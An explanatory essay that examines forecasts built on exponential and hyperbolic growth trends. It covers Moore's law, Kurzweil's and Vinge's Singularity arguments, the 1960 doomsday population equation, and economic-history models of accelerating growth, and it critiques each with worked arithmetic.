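# Extrapolating exponential growth in technology across a human lifetime

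## What does extrapolating exponential growth mean?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Money in a bank grows this way when it earns compound interest at a fixed rate, and several measures of technology have grown this way for decades at a stretch. Extrapolating such a trend means assuming it will continue at the same percentage rate and calculating where it will be at a later date.

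The standard example is the number of transistors, the tiny electronic switches that do the computing, on a single chip. In 1965, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, plotted a handful of data points and saw steady exponential growth. He expected it to last at least ten more years, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) recounts, and it lasted more than fifty. The average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, which works out to a doubling every 2.03 years.

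Some writers extrapolate trends like this one much further. They conclude that technology will change so fast that it transforms human life in unpredictable ways, a period they call the Singularity, and that many people now alive will see it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best known of them, expects it around 2045. Their conclusion depends on a long extrapolation, and its length matters a good deal. The calculations here assume a lifetime of 75 years.

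### Four forms of growth

Most arguments about long trends depend on which of four curves a quantity follows. In the formulas below, x is the quantity, x₀ is its starting value, and t is the elapsed time.

| Form | Formula | What happens each year | On an ordinary scale | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x = x₀ + at | x gains the same amount, a | Straight line | Rises ever more slowly |
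| Exponential | x = x₀ × 2^(t/D) | x gains the same percentage, and doubles every D years | Curve that keeps getting steeper | Straight line |
| S-curve (logistic) | x = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − M))) | x gains a percentage that starts near k and shrinks towards zero | Stretched S that levels off at the ceiling, K | Almost straight at first, then bends over and goes flat |
| Hyperbolic | x = x₀ × T / (T − t) | x gains a percentage that rises as x rises | Curve that turns vertical at time T | Bends upward, and still turns vertical at time T |

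On a logarithmic scale, equal vertical distances represent multiplying by the same factor, rather than adding the same amount as on an ordinary scale. The step from 1 to 10 therefore takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, and any change in the growth rate appears as a bend, which is why forecasters usually plot technology this way.

The four forms are closely related. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes three of them as a single equation, in which a quantity x grows at a speed of kx^r. If r = 0, the speed is constant and growth is linear. If r = 1, the speed is proportional to x and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. Subtracting kx²/K from the speed in the exponential case gives logistic growth, which levels off as x approaches K.

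That correction is easy to overlook early on. Biologists use the same equation for animal populations, where the ceiling is the number of animals a habitat can support. The textbook publisher OpenStax explains the slowing factor, (K − x)/K, as the fraction of that capacity still free. At 1% of the ceiling, a logistic quantity still grows at 99% of its original percentage rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90%. The percentage rate doesn't fall by half until the midpoint, M, where x reaches half the ceiling and the yearly additions stop getting bigger. So the early part of an S-curve looks very much like an exponential, and it is statistically hard to tell the two apart from early data.

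Hyperbolic growth is the least familiar of the four. Ord illustrates it with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. Each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Speed has risen fourfold after three years and eightfold after three and a half, and at four years the formula has no finite value. Exponential growth with a two-year doubling time would have raised speed fourfold by then.

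Mathematicians call such a date a singularity. Futurists borrowed the word for the Singularity, a claim about human life that doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite; the usual view is that some limit will prevent this. He notes that Kurzweil himself thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. Ord also shows that a rising percentage growth rate does not by itself lead to infinity. If the rate rises only in proportion to the logarithm of the quantity, the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite on every date.

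A real quantity may not stay on one exponential curve. *Physical Growth of Infants and Children* (Graber, 2025) reports that full-term babies double their birth weight by five months. If their weight kept doubling every five months, they would weigh about 28 times their birth weight by their second birthday. They actually weigh just under four times their birth weight at that age, and from then until puberty they gain about 2 kg a year, which is linear growth.

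### The arithmetic of 75 years

Compound growth over a lifetime can be modest or absurdly large, depending on the rate. The economist Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the US economy has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, a quantity doubles every 35 years and grows by a factor of 1.02^75, or about 4.4, in 75 years.

A two-year doubling time means growth of about 41% a year. Over 75 years, it gives 37.5 doublings, which multiply the starting number by 2^37.5, or about 200 billion. If growth continued at this rate from 58.2 billion transistors in 2021, the average microprocessor of 2096 would have about 10^22 transistors. A gram of silicon contains about 2 × 10^22 atoms, so a one-gram chip would have about two atoms per transistor.

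If the doubling stops after 20 years, the quantity will have doubled ten times, so it will end the 75 years about 1,000 times larger instead of 200 billion times larger. Two forecasters who agree on the present growth rate could therefore differ by a factor of 190 million just because they disagree about when the trend ends.

Errors in the growth rate change the result much less than errors in how long the growth lasts. Being wrong about the end date by a decade changes the result by a factor of 32. Using the measured doubling time of 2.03 years instead of two lowers the 75-year result by about a third, and a 10% error, with a true doubling time of 2.2 years, lowers it by a factor of about 11. The true doubling time would have to be 7.5 years to lower the result as much as growth stopping after 20 years would, and that error is too large to make with fifty years of data.

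So when a trend ends matters more than how precisely its rate is measured, at least where the record is long. With only three or four years of data, the measured rate may be badly off. Real trends seldom stop abruptly, and on an S-curve the slowdown is spread over several doubling times. But a ceiling 1,000 times the present level still leaves room for only about ten more doublings, however much time passes.

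### Extrapolation and base rates

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 forecasting studies, describes trend extrapolation as fitting a curve to past data and then extending it into the future. Success depends on picking a suitable curve, and the data do not always show which curve is suitable. For example, researchers in one of the reviewed studies tried both an exponential and a logistic curve for concrete skyscrapers.

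Another way to forecast is to ignore the curve and look at what happened in similar cases. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a project that illustrates both methods. In the 1970s he led a team that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, when they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The answers clustered around two years. The team had extrapolated from its progress so far, and its forecast horizon, meaning how far ahead a forecast extends, was two years.

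Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that around 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

The other teams were a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster chooses as comparable. The 40% was a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in that set. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting for the specifics of the current case.

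His team took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the method. His case for base rates is more general. The first chapters were easier than the later ones, and nobody could have foreseen the particular illnesses, divorces and quarrels with officials that delayed the work. But the other teams had met troubles of their own, and the time they took already included those delays.

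We can treat a technology trend the same way, though choosing the reference class is harder. Growth in transistor counts is an exponential trend, an electronics trend, and a trend that has already lasted fifty years. Each of these classes may have a different base rate for lasting another 75 years, and the data don't determine which class to use.

### Three questions about a trend

Arguments that run from a rising curve to a transformed world tend to treat three questions as one.

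Extrapolation directly addresses the question of whether the measure will keep growing. Answering yes means only that the straight line on the logarithmic scale will continue.

**Will the growth rate itself rise?** A plain exponential grows at a constant percentage rate. On an ordinary scale, it always seems to take off near the right-hand edge of the chart, wherever the chart ends, so this isn't evidence that the present moment is special. An upward bend on a logarithmic scale would be evidence of real acceleration, but even that depends on the choice of measure. Ord gives the example of computer chess. Programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

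**Will its growth change how people live?** Our World in Data points out that computer users care about the speed and cost of computing, not transistor counts themselves. Jones adds that although a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, nobody is 100 million times more productive. Some measures can even become infinite without much consequence. If a machine's error rate falls to zero, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but this only means that the machine has become perfectly reliable.

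Growth that looks unremarkable on a chart can also add up to a large change. At 2% a year, an economy grows almost twentyfold over 150 years. A forecast of a Singularity depends on a change in how people live, but a chart of past growth is direct evidence only about whether the measure will keep growing.

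## What is the trend argument for a Singularity?

Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known attempt to predict a transformed human life from charts of past growth. He expects AI to match people by 2029, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that it will then "do everything that any human being can do". He expects the Singularity around 2045, as people merge with machine intelligence and multiply their own intelligence. He gave that date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he writes that the world is still on schedule.

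His dates for life extension start earlier. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected life expectancy to pass 100 years by 2019, reach 120 by 2029 and become indefinite by 2099. He later wrote a book with the physician Terry Grossman subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. Even without life extension, a person born after 1970 who lives for 75 years will be alive in 2045.

### The law of accelerating returns

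Kurzweil calls the trend behind these dates the law of accelerating returns. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use current tools to design better ones, so the next improvement comes sooner. A technology that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more money, which further speeds up its improvement. Kurzweil thinks biological evolution accelerated in a similar way, and he treats technology as its continuation.

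He accepts that progress from any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. But he holds that a new method then takes over, so the overall trend stays exponential.

The essay models computing power per dollar, V, as proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, which accumulates at a speed proportional to V. So V grows at a speed proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending on computing grow exponentially too, which makes V's percentage growth rate rise exponentially. He calls this double exponential growth. Like the quantity in Ord's example, whose growth rate rises with its logarithm, V never reaches infinity.

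The model produces exponential growth because Kurzweil assumes that the feedback is exactly proportional, which means r = 1 in Ord's equation, where speed is kx^r. The correct value of r can only be determined from data. If each improvement made the next one harder to find, r would be below 1, and growth would be slower than exponential unless spending rose enough to compensate.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

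Kurzweil writes that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. His figure follows if we count each whole decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 10 × 4 = 40, and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. The total is:

10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years

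The same method also reproduces his claim that a century of progress will take 25 calendar years. The first decade provides 20 years of progress, the second provides 40, and the next five years, at eight times the original rate, provide the last 40.

Counting this way overstates the total, because the rate reaches its closing level only at the end of each decade. With continuous compounding, the century brings (10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years of progress, and the first hundred of them take 30 calendar years. About half of the total falls in the 2090s. The running total is only about 310 years by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, so most of the headline total comes long after that date. The total is also sensitive to the doubling time, and would be about 900 years if the rate of progress doubled every 20 years instead of every ten.

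A more basic difficulty is what a "year of progress" measures. Kurzweil equates the rate of progress with the rate of paradigm shifts, meaning fundamental changes of method, and says that the time a shift takes is halving every decade. That would require a way to count paradigm shifts and to judge that they are of equal size. If we use quantities that people do measure, and count a year of progress as the amount gained in the starting year, the same arithmetic gives wildly different answers:

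| What we count as progress | Yearly gains double every | Years of progress in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Any quantity that grows linearly | Never | 100 |
| The US economy, at 2% a year | 35 years | About 315 |
| Kurzweil's rate of progress | 10 years | About 14,800 |
| Transistors per chip | 2 years | About 3 quadrillion |

The lack of a unit also makes the claim hard to test. Kurzweil estimates that the whole 20th century amounted to about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If the rate has doubled every decade since then, the period from 2000 to the end of 2026 amounts to about 79 such years, or three times the progress of the century that produced the airplane, the transistor and nuclear power. Many people would find that implausible, but without an agreed measure they can't show that it is false.

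A common objection to the trend argument mistakes hyperbolic growth for exponential growth. In *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess equates the 20th century's progress with 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He then supposes that the next 20 years' worth takes 14 calendar years, the next takes seven, and so on. By the fifteenth step, less than 30 years from the start, a whole 20th century of change happens in about eight hours, which Bess considers absurd. But intervals that keep halving add up to a finite time, so this growth is hyperbolic. If the rate instead doubles every ten years, successive blocks take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 calendar years, and the fifteenth, in the mid-2040s, takes 11 months. That is still an extraordinary claim, though a much weaker one than the claim Bess rejects.

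### The chart of computing power per dollar

The best evidence in Kurzweil's argument is a chart of how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. For the 2001 version, he plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the 20th century by their speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The machines use five successive technologies: electromechanical devices like those in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and chips. Moore's law covers only chips. Speed per dollar is also closer to what computer users care about than transistor counts are.

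The data points curved upward on a logarithmic scale. Computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the data and extended it through the 21st century.

To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil estimated the capacity of the brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His curve reached that level for $1,000 around 2023, and the capacity of ten billion brains, roughly the whole human race, around 2049. He points out that even a large error in the brain estimate would not move these dates much. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error shifts a date by only 3.3 years. This assumes that growth continues until computing power reaches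 the required level.

The version of the chart in *The Singularity is Nearer* shows the best value for money achieved from 1939 to 2023, which Kurzweil describes as a roughly straight line. He writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation, or a doubling about every 16 months. The curve he fitted in 2001 implies a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period. The comparison is rough because the two charts choose machines somewhat differently, but it suggests that exponential growth continued while the acceleration did not. A Singularity by 2045 is harder to argue for without that acceleration.

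### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's other famous chart covers the history of life as well as technology. Each point is a major event, plotted on logarithmic scales by how long ago it happened and how much time passed before the next one. Early events are billions of years apart and recent ones only decades apart, so the points slope down towards the present in a nearly straight line.

This pattern could come from the way people remember history. Suppose a historian lists one event for every halving of the distance to the present: 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years ago. The gaps between events are 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years. History seems to accelerate only because the historian lists more events from the recent past. A historian with the same habit in 1500 would have seen events speeding up towards 1500.

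The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis collected the data for a central version of the chart and later became one of its critics. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) lists his 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. On average, each is about 2.2 times closer to the present than the one before, which is roughly what the historian's habit would produce. Modis himself writes that fading memory would be enough to explain the whole pattern. An acquaintance had told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wonders whether people in a thousand years will have heard of either.

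The acceleration may still have been real. Early humans took tens of thousands of years over their first few inventions, and memory alone is unlikely to explain the difference from modern times. But the chart cannot be used to distinguish real acceleration from an effect of memory. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann already had the impression that history was approaching some singularity, as we would expect under either explanation.

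Modis is frank about other weaknesses in his data:

- One of his timelines came without dates, so he supplied them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses. He says the other timelines heavily influenced both.
- One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.
- Only one timeline, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the entire period with dates. Most of the others came from specialists, who listed events in their own fields.
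- He reduced 302 events to 28 milestones by looking for clusters, using time intervals that get shorter towards the present.

He also had no separate measure of how much each milestone changed the world. He assumed that all 28 were about equally important, and defined importance as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone, so a milestone with half the gap after it brought twice the change. His curve of accelerating change is therefore derived from the spacing of the dates and provides no evidence beyond them.

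Modis extended the series using two curves, both compatible with the past milestones. An exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. A fit based on an S-curve, which matched the data slightly better, put them in 2033, 2078 and 2146.

Kurzweil answers the charge that he picked convenient events by arguing that lists from different compilers show the same acceleration. Modis counts 12 of the 15 lists as independent. Their agreement shows that the pattern isn't one person's quirk, but it can't rule out a bias shared by all the compilers, who looked back from roughly the same date.

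Kurzweil doesn't use this chart to date the Singularity. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he calls one writer's attempt to extend its line "utterly invalid" because both scales are logarithmic. He writes that the chart's only point is that there has been acceleration. In his reply to Modis in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor et al., 2012), he defends the computing trend at length and does not discuss the milestones. His forecast therefore depends mainly on the chart of computing power per dollar.

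### Vinge's argument from superhuman intelligence

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) argues that technology will soon create minds more intelligent than ours, and that those minds will then drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds, on an ever shorter timescale. Vinge names four ways this might begin: intelligent computers, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain.

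For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* points out that Kurzweil's definition, which is based on how fast technology changes, is vaguer. It would be easier to tell whether Vinge's Singularity had happened.

Vinge uses a trend mostly to estimate when the Singularity will happen. Three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He concluded that superhuman intelligence would arrive within 30 years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His argument requires hardware to keep improving only until it reaches the necessary level. After that, the trend would depend on the superhuman intelligences.

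Nobody knew how much computing power it would take to match the brain. At a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most researchers believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every year, closing the gap would take about 10 years in the first case and 33 in the second. Vinge also said his forecast might fail if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and people would have very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

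### The argument in four premises

Eden and colleagues summarize what they call the Argument from Acceleration. It begins with the claims that technological progress has long been accelerating and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several more decades. To get from there to a transformed human life, Kurzweil's version needs four premises:

1. The trend is real.
2. It survives the exhaustion of each technology.
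3. The measure tracks capability.
4. Capability transforms life.

The trend in computing power per dollar is real. The data cover many decades and come from machines whose speed and price people could record at the time. The milestones are much weaker evidence.

Kurzweil's evidence that the trend outlives each technology is that computing has already switched technologies four times. Four cases are a very small sample for estimating a base rate, and they all come from a single trend.

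The third premise is about what computing power can do. Kurzweil agrees that hardware as powerful as a brain would not be enough without the right software, but he argues that software improves exponentially too. In his reply to Modis, he gives the example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. This example covers only one kind of problem, however. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a key disagreement between Kurzweil and critics such as Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen is how fast our understanding of intelligence is progressing. More recently, Kurzweil has pointed to AI breakthroughs that came sooner than even experts expected, which he credits to new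 algorithms and large amounts of data as well as cheaper computing.

For the last premise, Kurzweil relies on the idea of a threshold. When the network that became the Internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, and the effects were far greater, although the growth looks identical on a logarithmic scale. So steady exponential growth can have a sudden effect on people's lives. It can also have less effect than one would expect from the numbers, as Jones's comparison of transistor counts with productivity showed.

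The argument needs all four premises. A forecaster who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about 41%. However, Kurzweil's date of 2045 doesn't require the trend to last another lifetime. At the pace in his latest book, computing power per dollar would double 13 or 14 times between the end of 2026 and 2045, compared with about 56 times in 75 years.

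## What became of earlier curves that ran to infinity?

Kurzweil's curves never reach infinity, but other forecasters have fitted hyperbolic curves, which reach it at a particular time. Several of those dates have passed. The most famous date was Friday, 13 November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

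They started from the logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles reasonably well. They suspected that human populations grow differently because people communicate. A larger population can cooperate on a larger scale, which might make life safer and more productive. If so, the percentage growth rate would rise as the population grew, instead of falling.

To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958. They left out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit was:

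N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7%. The date had a stated margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) points out that it was von Foerster's birthday.

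The paper makes the formula sound very dependable. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his own time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper considers its own extrapolation short because it goes only 4% beyond the end of the record. But 4% of two thousand years is most of a lifetime, and a hyperbolic curve can double infinitely many times in that span.

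### Why the equation reaches infinity

The authors assumed that the percentage growth rate is proportional to a power of the population, which we can call b. The population then grows at this speed:

dN/dt = c × N^(1 + b)

This is Ord's equation with r = 1 + b. The fitted value of b was 1/0.99, or almost exactly 1, so take b = 1. The speed is then cN², and the easiest way to see what happens is to follow 1/N instead of N:

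d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −(1/N²) × cN² = −c

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, which means it reaches zero at some finite date, T, when N is infinite. Solving for N gives N = 1/(c(T − t)), which is the doomsday formula with an exponent of 1.

The same thing happens for any b above zero, though on a different date, because N^(−b) then falls at the constant rate bc. If b is zero, growth is exponential and there is no such date.

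With b = 1, the growth rate is 1/(T − t), which is 1% a year when 100 years remain, 2% when 50 remain and 10% when ten remain. The population always doubles in half the time that is left.

### The formula and the record

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth from the formula |
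|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion | 26% |

For decades the real population was larger than the formula predicted. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that this was still true in 1994, halfway between the original paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. By 2010 the data no longer supported the formula.

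The growth rate had started falling much earlier. Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Because the total is the sum of all past growth, it responds late, and anyone who checked only the total would have seen nothing wrong for a quarter of a century after growth began to slow.

Falling fertility broke the relation. The formula assumes that a more productive society turns its extra resources into more surviving children, as societies did for most of history. In the 20th century, couples in one country after another began to have fewer children than they could feed, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. Extra production then made people richer instead of more numerous.

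The formula would have failed anyway. Under it, the population would have doubled in about three and a half years from the start of 2020. By the end of that period, half of all people would have been under four years old, even if nobody had died.

The paper argued for birth control, so it would be unfair to treat it only as a failed prediction. It called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that this meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. It predicted that this would be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned proposals such as taxing larger families heavily. Fertility has since fallen about that far. Yakovenko cites a 2024 newspaper report that the world was about to drop below the rate that keeps a population constant, or already had.

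Yakovenko also refitted the curve with data up to 2023. He found that population growth was hyperbolic only from about 1700 to 2000, on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030, and that a much slower curve fits the previous eleven thousand years. So the two-thousand-year record behind the doomsday equation probably contained more than one growth pattern. Yakovenko predicts that the population will instead peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, but this is also an extrapolation and may already be wrong. At 1% growth a year, the population would have passed 8.23 billion in 2025.

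### Henry Adams and the square root of history

The historian Henry Adams had put a date on the limit of human thought half a century earlier. His essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, dated January 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, compares history to a substance that passes from ice to water to steam. Adams thought society changed phase around 1600, when the mechanical science of Galileo and Bacon displaced religion, and again around 1900, with electricity.

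He assumed that the length of each phase in years was the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, so the religious phase before it must have lasted 90,000. The electric phase would last √300, or about 17 and a half years by his reckoning, until 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would follow and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase instead lasted until 2000, the limit would come around 2025.

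Both dates depend on the unit of time, and a rule about history shouldn't give different answers in different units. If the mechanical phase is counted as 30 decades, its square root is about 5.5 decades, or 55 years, and the limit moves from 1921 to 1978. Counting in months moves it to 1905.

The rule doesn't lead to a final date either. The square root of four years is two, the next is 1.4, and the phases after that continue forever at just over a year each. The series ends in 1921 only because Adams stopped after the ethereal phase. He was also vague about what would happen then, saying it might be a very long standstill or a change as great as that from water to vapor. He left it to physicists to find the correct values.

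### Stine's trend curves

The rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine had better data. His 1961 article, excerpted in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, plots the highest speed at which people could travel. It begins with a runner at 10 mph and a horse at 30. Trains rose from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905, and aircraft from 30 mph in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in 1952. Each kind of vehicle's speed leveled off, but a faster kind replaced it, so the overall curve kept getting steeper, even on a logarithmic scale.

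In 1953, US Air Force researchers used this curve to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, the year Sputnik launched. Experts who relied on judgment did worse. Early in 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and put the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980 and the first trip to the Moon in the 1990s. The actual dates were 1961 and 1969.

Stine's method had worked for a few years ahead, but it failed completely when he followed the curve twenty years out, to near-infinite speed by 1982. He admitted that he had no idea how engineers would achieve it. Apollo crews reached about 25,000 mph in the late 1960s, and nobody has traveled appreciably faster since.

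Stine wrote that all trend curves went to infinity before 2000. He predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. When the writer Damien Broderick (1996) asked him about these forecasts decades later, he replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

### From population to economic output

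Speed records had no theory behind them, but economists have a fairly good explanation of why growth might accelerate. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, more people produce more ideas, and better technology lets the land feed more people. If the population always grows to the limit that technology allows, its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size, which is the case of b = 1 again. Kremer found that this relation fitted population estimates going back a million years.

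Roodman shows how the same feedback works in a whole economy. Suppose it has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, investment adds as much to every input as the economy produces:

- The inputs double from 1 to 2. Twice the labor, capital and skills doubles output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4.
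- The inputs then triple from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.
- In the next generation the inputs rise sevenfold, to 42, and output rises 49-fold, to 1,764.

The economist Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society invests in it. That assumption is convenient but hard to defend, since richer societies spend more on research.

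In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed instead that world output has grown through a sequence of exponential modes: hunting, farming and industry. The doubling time is roughly constant within each mode and far shorter in each new one. Extrapolating from the earlier jumps, he suggested that the economy might double in days or weeks in the next mode. Roodman, replying to Garfinkel in a later debate, points out that such a sequence can also run to infinity, as a hyperbola does, because the mode after the next one could arrive within days and double output in seconds.

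Roodman's own model is an equation for hyperbolic growth in which random shocks, such as plagues and wars, speed up or delay growth. He fitted it to data that begin in 10,000 BCE, when four million people each produced $400 per year, and end in 2019, when world output was $73.6 trillion. He then simulated 10,000 possible histories. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles, which is a close fit. When he started the simulations from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) gives the same median.

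That range covers bad luck and imprecise estimates, but not the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. Roodman tested the equation with hindcasts, each time fitting the model only to earlier data and forecasting the next point. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and the four data points since 1990 were all low relative to the forecasts. The model underestimated the speed of industrial growth and did not predict the recent lack of acceleration.

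Roodman estimates the exponent b for world output at about 0.55. A smooth curve with that exponent, no random shocks and an infinity in 2047 would have multiplied output by 2.6 between 2000 and 2019, but output actually doubled. On that curve, the economy would be growing at about 9% a year by 2026. The more common forecast, which Roodman calls reasonable, is that growth will settle at 2.5% or less.

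He doesn't expect output to become infinite, because the time new technologies take to spread is enough to keep it finite. When he added natural resources that a growing economy can exhaust, his simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than steady-growth models suggest. That seems a fair conclusion from the theory, but it is a much weaker claim than a predicted date.

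### How much the ancient data can show

The argument for a long acceleration depends on figures for periods when almost nobody counted people. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces most of Kremer's numbers to a 1978 work by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman quotes them on their early figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

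Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examined these sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A single jump to a higher growth rate fits at least as well. The most reliable datasets, some of them archeological, gave weak evidence against the hyperbola.

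How much population growth appears to have accelerated depends heavily on the population at the time of Christ, which is uncertain. The doomsday formula gives about 95 million people, and the curve that Yakovenko fitted to newer estimates gives about 190 million. If the population grew from roughly 4.5 million in 10,000 BCE to about 580 million in 1693, the lower figure means that the average doubling time fell from about 2,300 years before Christ to 650 years afterwards. With the higher figure, it fell only from about 1,850 years to 1,050.

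The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that an error of this size in the population of 1 CE would undo any conclusion about ancient growth rates. But he replied that removing the unreliable figures also removes evidence against steady acceleration, and that the better data since 1500 show growth speeding up. He also argued that a hyperbola is the simpler hypothesis, since a series of separate exponentials needs a date and a growth rate for each jump. Roodman adds that growth rates don't have to rise in strict proportion to output, as they did in Kremer's model, for the curve to reach infinity, because any b above zero is enough.

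Garfinkel's objection seems decisive against the claim that ten thousand years of data point to a date in the 21st century. It is weaker against the idea that growth can accelerate, which has support from theory and from the last few centuries. A single smooth trend would itself be a reason to forecast more acceleration, but if growth came in a few jumps, a forecaster has to ask what would cause another one.

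### When the acceleration stopped

The blogger Scott Alexander dates the end of the trend to around 1960 in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). In the figures he uses, the world economy's doubling time had been shrinking for thousands of years until then and was on course to reach zero in the early 21st century.

Alexander's explanation is the demographic transition. In the old loop, more output meant more food, more people and more inventors. Industrial societies began putting extra output into machines, and "tractors can't invent things". Output could keep growing, but it no longer automatically increased the number of people who have ideas.

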